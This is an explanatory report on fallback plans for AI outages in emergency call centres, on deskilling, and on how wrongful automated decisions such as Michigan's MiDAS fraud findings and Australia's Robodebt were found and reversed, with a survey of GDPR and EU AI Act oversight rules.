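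An emergency operator must answer the call and start asking questions immediately, even if a second provider will be ready in five minutes. The caller's condition may get worse by the minute, and someone whose heart has stopped may die before the service finishes switching providers. Police, by contrast, can usually postpone a retrospective face search and ask a shop for its payment records in the meantime.

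### AI in emergency call centres

How much a call centre loses in an outage depends on what it has handed over to the AI:

| What the AI does | What happens when it stops | Possible fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Transcribes or translates calls | Operators type notes, and some can't understand the caller | Paper forms and a telephone interpreting service |
| Warns of a possible emergency, such as a cardiac arrest | Operators hear no warning | The usual questions about consciousness and breathing |
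| Suggests how urgent a call is | Operators set the priority themselves | Printed question cards |
| Answers callers itself | Its calls go to the operators or go unanswered | More operators, with less urgent calls postponed |

Losing a tool that only gives warnings may do little harm. Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues tested one in Copenhagen in a randomised trial published in 2021. The software listened for signs of cardiac arrest and alerted the call handler in about half of the cases it suspected. Among those that really were cardiac arrests, handlers recognised 93.1% with the alert and 90.5% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Handlers without alerts still answered every call and asked their usual questions. Losing software that answers calls is much more serious, because callers then have nobody to talk to.

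Emergency services have lost ordinary software too. On 19 July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers worldwide. Alaska's state police announced that many emergency call centres in the state weren't working properly and published other phone numbers to ring. The numbers gave people another way to reach help, but only if they saw the announcement.

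On 26 October 1992, London's ambulance service began relying fully on new software to choose and send ambulances. The software lost track of vehicles, and as delays grew, people rang again, adding to the calls. Staff returned to a partly manual method the next day. On 4 November the software froze because a programmer had left in code that gradually used up a server's memory. The changeover to the backup server failed too, and the official inquiry found that the service hadn't properly tested it. Staff then wrote calls on paper and sent ambulances by radio and telephone, which they could do without the failed computer.

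### How many operators a call centre needs

Suppose a call centre receives 60 four-minute calls an hour. That makes 240 minutes of work, enough to keep four operators talking continuously. If AI normally handles half of the calls, the operators have 120 minutes of work, which four of them can manage comfortably because each is busy only half the time.

When the AI fails, the same four operators must spend every minute on calls to keep up. If several people call at once, a queue forms, and the operators never have enough quiet time to clear it. In practice, nobody can talk for 60 minutes an hour. If each operator can spend 50 minutes on calls, the four together can take 50 calls an hour while 60 arrive, so the queue grows by ten callers an hour. After an outage of three and a half hours, 35 people are waiting, and the last of them will wait about 42 minutes.

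Call centres use a standard formula, called Erlang C, to work out how many operators they need. Let a be the workload, measured in operators' continuous work, s the number of operators and C the chance that a caller has to wait. The average wait is then

C × (length of a call) / (s − a).

The formula works only if s is greater than a, because otherwise the queue keeps growing. It assumes that calls arrive at random, that their length varies and that nobody hangs up. These are the results for this call centre, leaving out breaks:

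| Situation | Operators | Callers who have to wait | Average wait over all callers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI takes half the calls | 4 | 17% | 21 seconds |
| AI fails | 4 | Nearly all, eventually | Keeps growing |
| AI fails | 5 | 55% | 2 minutes 13 seconds |
| AI fails | 6 | 28% | 34 seconds |
| AI fails | 7 | 14% | 11 seconds |

Five operators are enough to stop the queue from growing without limit, but it takes seven to keep callers from waiting longer than they did before the AI failed. Even seven may be too few if operators have to write everything by hand. If this lengthens each call from four minutes to five, the average wait with seven operators is 49 seconds.

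Keeping three spare operators in the building day and night would cost about $1.05 million a year at $40 an hour, which may be more than the AI saves. The call centre could instead train supervisors to take calls and pay other staff to be on standby. A neighbouring centre could also help, unless it uses the same AI provider and has lost half of its capacity too.

### Drills and lost skill

Spare staff are useful only if they can still do the work. If software answers every routine call for two years, new operators may never have handled one, and experienced operators may have forgotten which questions to ask.

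The best-known evidence that people lose skill after using AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to highlight possible growths on the screen. They compared examinations without AI from the three months before its introduction with examinations without AI from the three months after. The doctors' adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which they found at least one growth of a kind that can become cancerous, fell:

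| Type of examination | Number of examinations | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before the AI's introduction | 795 | 28.4% |
| After its introduction, without AI | 648 | 22.4% |
| After its introduction, with AI | 734 | 25.3% |

The first two rows differ by six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The doctors may have grown used to having the AI direct their attention and looked less carefully without it. But the researchers didn't randomly assign doctors to use AI or not, so something else may have changed at the same time. The centres carried out 1,382 examinations in the second period, compared with 795 in the first, so the doctors may have been more tired or hurried. The detection rate with AI was also lower than the original rate without it. The later patients may have had fewer growths to find, or the doctors may have lost skill that the AI only partly made up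 for.

The study therefore gives reason to worry about lost skill, but it doesn't establish how large the loss is. It is also unclear whether the result applies to emergency operators, who listen to callers instead of watching a screen. An emergency service could measure any loss of skill among its own operators by giving them similar recorded calls every few months, without AI, and comparing how often they choose the right priority.

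Regular practice is a sensible precaution even without better evidence. The call centre could switch off the AI for an hour each month, with extra operators present in case the queue grows. It should hold some drills at night, when fewer supervisors are available. A drill can reveal problems such as an out-of-date telephone list or an operator who has never seen the paper form. Operators could also work an occasional shift without the AI, since an hour a month may be too little to maintain a skill.

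Recruiters can practise at much lower risk by reading a batch of applications without scores, as the hospital's recruiter A already does every time. This practice matters most for newer staff who, unlike the hotline workers in Allegheny County, didn't learn the job before the software arrived.

### A fallback plan for a call centre

Suppose the call centre's AI greets every caller, handles the 30 non-urgent calls an hour itself and passes the 30 urgent ones to the four operators. A supervisor is on duty, and two more operators are on call at home. The plan might look like this:

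| Stage | What staff and equipment do | Who is in charge |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A separate computer makes a test call every 30 seconds, and two failures in a row start the fallback. Any operator can also start it. | The operator who notices, or the automatic test |
| Transfer | The telephone system sends every call to a person. Operators ring back callers who were cut off. | Supervisor |
| First half hour | The supervisor asks each caller two or three questions, passes urgent calls to the four operators and notes the others' numbers. | Supervisor |
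| After half an hour | The two on-call operators arrive. All seven people answer calls and ring back those who had to wait. | Supervisor |
| Record-keeping | Staff fill in numbered paper forms with the time, location, telephone number, problem, priority and ambulance sent. | Each operator |
| Return to service | The AI passes test calls for half an hour, then takes a few non-urgent calls, then all of them. | Head of the call centre |

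The trigger can't depend on the provider's announcement. On 3 September, OpenAI's first notice appeared about 15 minutes after its routing error began, and this centre would have received 15 calls by then. The test may start the fallback unnecessarily, but a false alarm adds only a few busy minutes.

The transfer has to work without the AI provider, so the telephone system needs its own list of where to send calls and its own record of callers' numbers. At any moment the AI is handling about two non-urgent calls (30 × 4 ÷ 60), and those callers will be cut off when it fails. Operators should ring them back quickly, because the AI may have misjudged how urgent their problems were.

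Sorting the calls helps in the first half hour, when only five people are available. If all five answered calls in turn, callers would wait 2 minutes 13 seconds on average. If the supervisor instead questions each caller for half a minute, an urgent caller waits about 30 seconds for the supervisor and, after the questions, about 21 seconds for an operator. The supervisor should pass any caller who can't answer clearly to an operator.

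By the time the two on-call operators arrive, the supervisor will have noted about 15 non-urgent callers. Ringing them back takes an hour of work in total, but the seven people have enough spare time between them to match about three full-time operators, so it takes them roughly 20 minutes. If the AI is withdrawn for weeks rather than interrupted for hours, the centre needs a new rota so that on-call staff can rest.

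Paper forms are slower than online forms but less likely to fail at the same time as the AI system. Claude had two outages on 13 November 2026, the same day that Microsoft's email and office services failed, according to Hindustan Times' *Claude suffers two outages in one day*. Anthropic has not blamed Microsoft for its wider problems, but a call centre that used Claude and kept its backup forms in Microsoft's online software could have lost both. After an outage, one person should copy the paper forms into the normal records and another should check them, so that the service can investigate any delay.

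The centre shouldn't return to the AI at the first sign of recovery, since OpenAI's July outage had a second wave. Some equipment may also need attention. After the September outage, OpenAI warned that some users of Codex's remote control might have to reconnect their phones. The half hour of test calls should include recordings of difficult emergencies, and staff should check that the AI passes each one to an operator. If the provider has changed the model, as Anthropic changed the safeguards on Fable 5, the centre should repeat all its acceptance tests before letting the AI speak to callers. The two extra operators should stay until the AI has handled its normal share of calls for an hour.

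## How wrong decisions are found, reversed and stopped

Wrong decisions can continue for years, because each person sees only their own case and may not know that software played a part. An outage is easier to detect, since a test call reveals within a minute that a call centre's AI has stopped answering. Michigan accused tens of thousands of people of unemployment fraud before it switched off the software responsible. Australia demanded money from about 433,000 people under a scheme called Robodebt, which had no proper legal basis. These cases show in detail why mistakes go uncorrected. They can't show how accurate AI models are, because both governments used rules that officials had written, not models that learn from data.

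### What a person needs to get a decision corrected

Suppose a hospital's software rejects a nurse because it doesn't recognise her foreign diploma. Correcting this takes several steps, and skipping any one can make the others ineffective.

| Step | What the hospital does | What happens otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Tells the nurse that software assessed her application, in a message that reaches her | She assumes that better candidates applied |
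| Specific reasons | Explains that it couldn't match her diploma to a recognised qualification | She has nothing to dispute |
| A new reviewer | Gives the original diploma to someone who took no part in the rejection | The first recruiter may repeat the mistake or defend it |
| Deadlines | Gives her two weeks from the day she receives the letter, and answers within one | Her time runs out before she knows about the rejection, or she waits indefinitely |
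| Suspension of the harm | Keeps an interview place open until it has answered | She wins her appeal after somebody else has the job |
| A search for others | Rereads every rejected application with a similar diploma | Only the people who complain benefit |

### Michigan's fraud software

In 2013, Michigan introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan describes in its *Opinion and Order Denying Motions by Fast Enterprises LLC*. When MiDAS found a mismatch between an employer's wage records and a person's benefit claim, it sent the person a questionnaire. If the person didn't answer within 10 days online or 14 days by post, the system recorded deliberate fraud. Some multiple-choice answers led to the same finding, even if the person said the mistake was unintentional. The software had no way to assess intent,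 which distinguishes fraud from a mistake.

The mismatch could be false, because the agency sometimes averaged wages over a whole quarter. Suppose someone earned $6,000 in the first six weeks of a 13-week quarter, then lost the job and claimed benefits. Averaging would show earnings of about $460 in every week, including the seven weeks without work.

The consultancy CSG Government Solutions had advised that MiDAS should only recommend decisions for an examiner to review. The agency instead let the software make fraud findings without that review. CSG's approach might not have worked well either, because examiners would have needed a manager's approval to go against a recommendation.

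People often had little chance to object. The questionnaires did not explain why the agency suspected fraud, and some went to online accounts that people no longer used, as the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan noted in another opinion. MiDAS also examined claims from the previous six years, so questionnaires went to people who had long since stopped receiving benefits. People had 30 days to appeal a fraud finding, but many learned of it only after the deadline. The agency then demanded the money back with interest and a penalty of two to four times the overpayment. If they didn't pay, it took their tax refunds and part of their wages.

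The agency was able to collect from Kristen Mendyk's wages without having a working address for her. It sent her questionnaire and fraud notices to an address where she no longer lived, and between May 2014 and July 2016 it took $5,983.71 from her tax refunds and wages. The letter it sent when it reconsidered her case in October 2016 also came back undelivered. Mendyk accepted that she should have updated her address and that she had reported the wrong wages, which she said was a mistake. She later admitted fraud in a settlement with the agency.

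The agency stopped automatic fraud findings in August 2015, after about 22 months. Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) reports on a review of cases involving 49,910 people, which ended two years later. These are the results for cases in which nobody had appealed:

| How the agency had found fraud | Cases | Fraud findings reversed on review |
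|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Software, followed by an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

In most of the reversed cases, people had received money they weren't entitled to but had not intended to defraud anyone, so they could still owe money after the reversal. The 85% is therefore an error rate for findings of fraud, not overpayment.

*Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024) gives higher figures, with an error rate of 93% and about 40,000 people wrongly accused. But the 93% comes from an early review of only some of the cases, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). The 40,000 matches the agency's May 2017 estimate of everyone whose case was under review, including people whose fraud findings it later upheld.

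The lower reversal rate for cases with an investigator may mean that investigators prevented some mistakes, or that they received stronger cases. The investigators were not an independent check, because staff could use the same decision rules as the software. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) describes the first 6,872 reversals in cases that involved staff. In 72% of them, the agency had averaged wages over a quarter, which the US Department of Labor later disallowed. A second investigator who followed the agency's rules would have made the same mistake.

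The agency set out to refund more than $20.8 million after its review. The State of Michigan (2022) also agreed to pay $20 million to settle a class action, seven years after the case began. A court approved the settlement for about 3,000 people in January 2024. The group was small partly because Michigan's Supreme Court had limited it to people from whom the state first collected money on or after 9 March 2015. Someone whose wages the state had started taking in 2014 could therefore get a refund but no share of the settlement.

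### Robodebt

Australia's Department of Human Services made a similar mistake with averages. It took people's income from tax records and spread it evenly over fortnights, although their benefits depended on what they earned in each fortnight. Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in six months of work, then spent six months on benefits with no income. Spread over the year, that is A$1,000 a fortnight, so the person would appear to have concealed A$1,000 in every fortnight on benefits.

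If people couldn't explain the difference, the department treated it as a debt. The Royal Commission that later investigated the scheme found that the department had done nothing to check such discrepancies before demanding explanations, as quoted in JURIST's *Australia Robodebt royal commission hands down findings, recommends referrals for prosecution* (2023). The Commission had no doubt that some people paid money they didn't owe because they couldn't prove otherwise. LSJ's *Crude cruel and unlawful robodebt royal commission findings* describes this as shifting the burden of proof from the agency to benefit recipients.

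The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026) reports that the government wrongly claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. The government took the money from later benefits, tax refunds and bank accounts.

The government conceded that it had no proper legal basis for debts based only on averaging. All of those debts were invalid, even if a proper calculation would also have shown an overpayment, so there is no reversal rate to compare with Michigan's 85%. In 2020 the government reduced every debt based wholly or partly on averaging to zero.

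In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services warned that averaging might not be consistent with the law. The proposal that ministers took to Cabinet in 2015 did not mention averaging. The scheme began in about July 2015 and faced heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, but the government kept raising debts from averages alone until November 2019.

Compensation is taking longer still. A 2021 settlement provided about A$112 million. The Royal Commission then uncovered thousands of documents, and in June 2026 the court approved up to A$475 million more. People whose money the government took can choose a fixed payment of A$1,750 without proving a loss, while others can get A$1,000 if they show that the debt claim harmed them. Those with larger losses can ask for an individual assessment. Services Australia expects individual payments to start in mid-2028, according to its page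 *New robodebt class action settlement*. The settlement also covers people who developed a psychiatric illness after someone close to them died, if a Robodebt claim materially contributed to the death.

About 125,000 people registered for the new settlement, according to the Deniliquin Pastoral Times' *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved*. That is fewer than a third of the people affected, though not all of them were eligible. The government had cancelled the debts without waiting for each person to apply.

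### Why appeals miss most errors

The people accused in Michigan appealed in only about 7% of cases. Appeals resolved 4,955 cases, and 62,784 went unchallenged. The agency's review then reversed about 44,100 of the unchallenged findings. Even if every appeal had succeeded, appeals would have corrected only about a tenth of the wrong findings.

Appeal results are also a poor guide to the error rate. In the year to September 2016, Michigan's administrative law judges reversed or changed 41% of the agency's decisions that came before them. The agency reversed 70% of the fraud findings that nobody had appealed. These figures cover different kinds of cases and periods, but a manager who took 41% as the software's error rate would have badly underestimated it.

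Job applicants probably appeal even less often. People in Michigan at least faced a demand for money once they learned of the accusation, while a rejected applicant may get a message with no explanation. Suppose an employer wrongly rejects 1,000 people. If 30% learn enough to suspect a mistake, 10% of those appeal and the reviewer reverses 80% of the appealed rejections, 24 people get another chance. A perfect reviewer would raise this to only 30. Giving all 1,000 people reasons that revealed the mistake would raise it to 80, even with the original reviewer.

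A successful appeal may also help only the person who brought it. Australia's Administrative Appeals Tribunal repeatedly rejected income averaging, but it heard first appeals in private and did not publish the decisions, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration*. Other people with the same kind of debt couldn't read the rulings and use them in their own cases. The department knew about the rulings, but The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023) reports that the official who ran its internal reviews admitted she had never read an important one from 2017.

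The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended publishing first-instance decisions that reach significant legal conclusions and telling senior officials about important ones. It also recommended explaining in plain language how automated decisions work, giving independent experts access to the rules, and generally not collecting a debt while someone disputes it. The Australian Government accepted the recommendations, some only in principle. An employer could similarly record the cause of every successful appeal and check whether it affected other applicants.

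### What changes with a learned model

Much of what went wrong in Michigan and Australia could also happen with a learned model. Whatever kind of software it uses, an organisation can remove the examiner, send notices to inactive accounts or start collecting money too soon. People also find it just as hard to appeal against a decision they don't understand.

Australian lawyers could see the problem with averaging from a description of the rule, before it had affected anyone. A learned model has no such short rule to read, so its faults may become apparent only from its results, which makes monitoring those results even more important.

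It is also harder to find everyone affected by a language model's error than everyone affected by a fixed rule. Michigan could in principle search its records for every case in which it had averaged quarterly wages. A language model that undervalues foreign diplomas may do so only when they appear with certain job titles or layouts, in which case no single search will find all the people affected. The employer would have to reassess the old applications with a corrected model or a human reviewer, then compare the results. To do this, it needs to keep the original applications, scores and reasons, because the provider may have changed or withdrawn the model by then.

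A language model's reasons for a decision are less reliable than those of a rule-based system, which can report exactly which rule led to the decision. The model's explanation may sound specific without describing what caused the decision, so an applicant could disprove the stated reason and still not find the actual fault. The reviewer should therefore decide the case again from the original evidence instead of only checking the explanation.

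### What job seekers want from an appeal

Applicants may value an appeal because it corrects mistakes, or because it treats them with respect even when nothing changes. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, tested this with 1,919 American job seekers. Each of them chose eight times between two hypothetical hiring systems. The researchers randomly varied each system's features, including the share of qualified applicants it wrongly rejected (10%, 20% or 30%). This is how much each change raised the probability that someone would choose a system:

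| Change to the hiring system | Increase, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Wrongful rejections fall from 30% to 10% | 28.5 |
| A person makes the decision, with AI screening or advice | 27.2 |
| A person reviews a rejection on request | 15.6 |
| Applicants can choose a human assessment from the start | 12.9 |
| Applicants get a meaningful explanation | 12.8 |
| Someone independent audits the system for bias | 6.8 |

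The value people placed on an appeal hardly changed whether the system wrongly rejected 10% or 30% of qualified applicants. If they wanted an appeal only to correct mistakes, one would expect them to value it much more at the higher error rate. Wang and colleagues had decided in advance to treat a change of up to five percentage points as negligible, and the result for appeals passed even a stricter test of three points. They conclude that applicants may value procedure partly for its own sake, so making a system more accurate doesn't replace the right to challenge it.

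The experiment does not establish why. Participants weren't told how well appeals worked, so they may have doubted that a system with many errors would have a good appeal process. Their choices were also hypothetical, while a real appeal takes time and may fail.

Participants only slightly preferred, by three percentage points, a person who decides with AI suggestions to one who sees only the applicants the AI has passed. This preference did not grow with the error rate, although only the first arrangement lets a person see the applications the AI would reject. An employer might therefore win applicants' approval with a recruiter who never sees rejected applications, or with an appeal that almost never succeeds. Applicants' preferences are a good reason to offer an appeal, but an employer can judge whether it works only by its results.

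### When to suspend a system that is still running

An organisation should decide in advance which results would make it suspend a system, because the people running it may later have reasons to keep using it. Australia's government expected the package that included Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion over five years. In Michigan, a fund that received fraud penalties and interest grew from just over $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016, and the state legislature used $10 million of it to help balance the budget.

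The most direct warning sign is a rise in the share of decisions that reviewers reverse. The organisation should measure this share in a random sample as well as in appeals, because most wrong decisions are never appealed. An employer could also use the four-fifths rule to check each position for group disparities, and suspend the tool for that position if one group's pass rate is below four-fifths of the highest group's rate and the gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

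Drift, a gradual or sudden change in a tool's results, can be hard to interpret. If a tool normally rejects 42% of 1,000 applications a month, chance alone will rarely move that rate by more than about three percentage points. A jump to 55% needs an explanation, but the explanation may be that different people applied. A reasonable rule would be to investigate at once and suspend the tool if nobody can explain the change within a few days.

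Neither Michigan nor Australia provides a tested threshold, so the following example uses invented figures. An agency's software makes 2,000 decisions a month, of which 5% are normally wrong. Each month, reviewers decide a random sample of 100 again. Once a year, a fault raises the error rate to 15%. Suspending the software for two weeks costs $20,000, because staff must decide 1,000 cases by hand at $20 each. Each wrong decision does $1,000 of harm to the person affected.

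| Suspend if reviewers reverse at least | Chance of a false alarm each month | Yearly cost of false alarms | Chance of catching the fault at the first check | Average harm if the fault lasts past that check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 in 100 | 12.8% | $30,700 | 98.8% | $2,500 |
| 10 in 100 | 2.8% | $6,800 | 94.5% | $11,700 |
| 12 in 100 | 0.4% | $1,000 | 83.6% | $39,100 |

The last column averages over faults the first check catches and those it misses. It includes 200 extra wrong decisions for each month a fault continues after that check. The harm before the first check is the same at every threshold.

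A threshold of ten is cheapest, at about $18,000 a year, compared with $33,000 for eight and $40,000 for twelve. But if a wrong decision does $10,000 of harm, eight becomes the cheapest. With a threshold of eight, the agency would have one or two false alarms a year, and managers would have to resist raising the threshold in response to an unnecessary suspension.

The calculation is correct only if reviewers recognise every wrong decision. In Michigan, 85% of the computer-only fraud findings were wrong, which would have exceeded any of these thresholds in the first month, but only if reviewers had applied the law instead of the agency's own decision rules. At least some reviewers should therefore come from outside the team that wrote the rules.

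Somebody must also have the power to act on the result. Any employee who handles cases should be able to put a doubtful one on hold. A named official whose budget and targets don't depend on the system should be able to suspend it without asking the people who run it. Restarting it should be harder than stopping it and require evidence that someone has found and fixed the cause. The Royal Commission also proposed a public body to monitor and audit automated decisions, which could help when senior officials want to keep using the system. Once the system stops, staff switch to the prepared manual process.

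### Reopening past decisions

Suspending a system prevents new mistakes, but the wrong decisions it has already made stay in force. In a court settlement, Michigan agreed to suspend all collection under the automated system and review its earlier fraud findings. An organisation should stop enforcing doubtful decisions before it starts reviewing them, because the review may take years.

The review should go back to when the fault began, not when somebody noticed it. If nobody knows when it began, the organisation can sample decisions from earlier and earlier months until the error rate falls to its normal level. The organisation should start with people who are still being harmed, such as those having money deducted from their wages, and correct their cases without waiting for them to apply. It must also find a way to reach people who have moved, perhaps through the employer or bank it collected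 the money from.

A refund may not repair all the harm a mistake caused. Carr describes people in Michigan who lost homes, went bankrupt and still failed credit checks years later. An agency that has reversed a fraud finding should therefore tell the courts, tax offices and lenders that relied on it. Police who discover that a face match was wrong should look for other arrests based on the same kind of evidence, and tell prosecutors and defence lawyers about them.

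An employer usually can't give a wrongly rejected applicant a job that someone else now holds. But it can offer the applicant an interview for the next suitable vacancy and delete the wrong score, so the same mistake doesn't count against them again. If a vendor reuses results across employers, as pymetrics did, it must also correct the result for every other employer that received it.

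## What the law requires

Data protection law in the European Union and Britain limits decisions made without human involvement. The EU's AI Act will require human oversight of high-risk software from December 2027. American rules on hiring rely mainly on notices, audits and the existing ban on discrimination.

### Limits on decisions made without a person

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, covers decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. The GDPR's preamble gives online recruitment without human intervention as an example. An organisation may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, if a law with suitable safeguards authorises them, or if the person explicitly consents. It must then let the person ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the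 result.

Article 22 applies only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so a company might try to avoid it by having one organisation calculate a score and another act on it. The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice (CJEU), closed much of this gap in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA judgment. SCHUFA is a German company that scores how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender refused a loan to a woman, whom the court calls OQ, after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked how SCHUFA had scored her, and it described its method only in broad terms, citing trade secrecy. It also argued that its customers made the decisions.

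The CJEU held that "decision" is broad enough to include a calculated score. SCHUFA produced its scores automatically, and according to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. When a score plays such a determining role, calculating it is itself the decision, so it is unlawful unless one of the three exceptions applies. The CJEU also reasoned that if only the bank's refusal counted, SCHUFA would not have to explain its scoring, and the bank couldn't explain it because it generally doesn't have the information.

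The judgment matters for recruitment because a vendor's "do not recommend" can have the same effect as a low credit score. If employers almost never look at those applicants, the law may treat the vendor as making the decision, whatever its contracts say about who is in control. But the court set no numerical threshold for how heavily others must rely on a score. Verfassungsblog (2023) notes that the court relied on the German court's description of what lenders did. A judge in a hiring case would need similar evidence about employers. Recruiters who shortlist 18% of the candidates in the bottom half of a ranking, as some did in the research on smaller hiring rounds, are not refusing "almost all" of them.

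Article 22 also stops applying once a person takes a real part in the decision, even if that person makes it worse. An employer can comply by adding a reviewer who corrects few of the tool's errors and overturns many of its correct outputs.

Britain loosened its version of the rule in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose provisions on automated decisions took effect in February 2026. An organisation can now let software make most significant decisions alone, provided it tells people about the decision and lets them respond, ask for a human to intervene and contest the result. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health information. Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if no person was meaningfully involved, which is why the ICO concluded that some employers were making automated decisions without realising it.

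A British employer can therefore reject the nurse automatically and wait for her to object. This saves staff time, but the law then protects only applicants who appeal, and people accused of fraud by Michigan's software appealed in only about 7% of cases.

### Human oversight under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets rules for AI systems according to their risk. Its list of high-risk uses, Annex III, includes software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates, some police systems, remote biometric identification, and software that sorts emergency calls or sets priorities for sending ambulances. The Act divides duties between the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it. For a hiring tool, these are usually the vendor and the employer.

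According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively. Those overseeing it must be able to understand its limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret its output, override or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. The Commission's *Article 26* page states that the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

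These duties cover much of what Sterz and colleagues think an effective reviewer needs, but they leave important details to the employer:

| What a reviewer needs | What the AI Act requires | What it doesn't specify |
|---|---|---|
| Power to change the outcome | Authority, and the ability to override an output or stop the system | Whether any interview places are still free |
| Knowledge to recognise an error | Competence, training and an understanding of the system's limits | Whether the reviewer gets evidence from outside the system |
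| Attention | Awareness of automation bias, and "necessary support" | How many cases one person may review in a day |
| A wish to prevent the harm | Nothing specific | Whether targets reward quick agreement |

Awareness of automation bias may do little to prevent it. In the experiment by Wilson and colleagues, even participants who rated the AI's recommendations as poor moved towards them in some conditions. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, also see a difficulty with enforcement. An authority trying to prove that a reviewer was biased towards the machine would need to know what an unbiased reviewer would have decided, which nobody can establish for many decisions. They suggest that the technical standards supporting the Act should refer to the latest research on how people work with AI.

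An authority could avoid part of this problem by testing reviewers with planted cases whose correct answers are known. It would then only have to show that reviewers follow wrong outputs too often, without explaining any single decision. But *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) warns that traditional compliance tests can't easily assess whether oversight is effective. An inspector can quickly check that an employer has a training certificate and an override button, but would need an experiment to find out whether recruiters notice mistakes.

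Article 26 also requires deployers to monitor the system, tell applicants they are using it, and suspend it if they have reason to think it presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. The Act sets no error rate for suspension, so an employer still needs its own threshold. Deployers must also keep the system's automatic logs for an appropriate period of at least six months. Michigan's software made automatic fraud findings for about 22 months, and the review ended two years after that, so an agency that kept logs for only six months would have deleted most of the logs it needed.

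Vendors that build recruitment tools on another company's language model may struggle to meet their own legal duties. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) describes a checklist for such tools that the researchers worked on with an Italian bank. The vendor is responsible for meeting the high-risk requirements, but the company behind the model may not give it the technical information it needs. The employer then knows even less about the tool, much like the bank that couldn't explain SCHUFA's score. The checklist can show a vendor which questions it can't answer, but the researchers haven't yet tested how well it works.

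### Two people for a face match

The AI Act also requires at least two competent people to separately verify and confirm any identification made by a remote biometric system, such as face recognition at a distance, before anyone acts on it. This requirement doesn't apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if it is disproportionate under EU or national law. Although a mistaken police identification can put an innocent person in jail, a country can therefore exempt its police from the requirement.

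Where the rule does apply, its value depends on what the two people look at. The Act requires them to verify the match separately but doesn't require either to find other evidence. If they compare the same two photographs, they will probably make many of the same mistakes. Suppose each of two officers would wrongly confirm half of all close lookalikes. Both would confirm 25% of them if their errors were independent, but 37.5% if their errors had a correlation of 0.5.

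Article 26 gives suspects a second protection, which has no exemption for disproportionate cases. Police may not make a decision with an adverse legal effect on someone based solely on the output of a retrospective biometric search. This would rule out an arrest like Alain Vizcay Osorio's in Kentucky, where the detective had allegedly done nothing to corroborate the match. It may not have protected Jalil Richardson, because police could argue that the line-up meant they no longer relied "solely" on the software, even though the software had selected him for it. Detroit's rules are stricter on this point, because they require reliable evidence from an independent source.

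Police will also need approval, either beforehand or within 48 hours, to search for a particular suspect or convicted person with such a system. The approval must come from a judicial authority, or from an administrative authority whose binding decisions the courts can review. Police won't need it for the initial identification of a possible suspect from "objective and verifiable facts directly linked to the offence". That exception may cover searches like the one that led to Robert Dillon's arrest, in which police start with a picture of an unknown person. The courts will have to decide whether a blurry photograph of a screen counts as a verifiable fact.

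The requirement to record every search in the police file may prove at least as useful. In Cleveland, detectives obtained a warrant without telling the judge that they had used face recognition. A record wouldn't force detectives to tell the judge, but the defence could ask to see it.

### Backup plans are mostly optional

The AI Act contains little about what happens when a system is unavailable. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, high-risk systems must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults. Providers "may" achieve this through redundancy, including backup or fail-safe plans, so they could also comply by other means. The duty also concerns the system's design, and a backup server at the vendor doesn't help a call centre if a government orders the vendor to withdraw its model.

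Article 14 of the Act requires that a system can stop in a safe state. This is useful for emergency services, provided that "safe" includes the people who depend on the service. Software that answers callers is in a safe state only if their calls go to human operators when it stops. The Act doesn't specify how many operators must be available or how often they must practise.

Other laws fill part of this gap. The EU's cybersecurity directive, NIS2, requires hospitals and many other important organisations to plan for business continuity. But a hospital could satisfy an inspector with good data backups even if none of its staff remember how to sort patients without software. Employers in other sectors usually have no comparable duty, but this matters less because they can postpone hiring decisions.

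### When the AI Act's duties begin

The EU postponed the high-risk duties in July 2026, days before most of them would have taken effect. The amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), is usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI. It attributes the unexpected difficulty of complying to late technical standards and the slow creation of national authorities.

| High-risk systems | Original date | New date |
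|---|---|---|
| Annex III uses, including recruitment, policing and emergency calls | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products that already have EU safety rules, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The National Law Review and *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026), by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, both confirm the change for Annex III. Until December 2027, a rejected applicant in the EU must rely on the GDPR and on employment and discrimination law.

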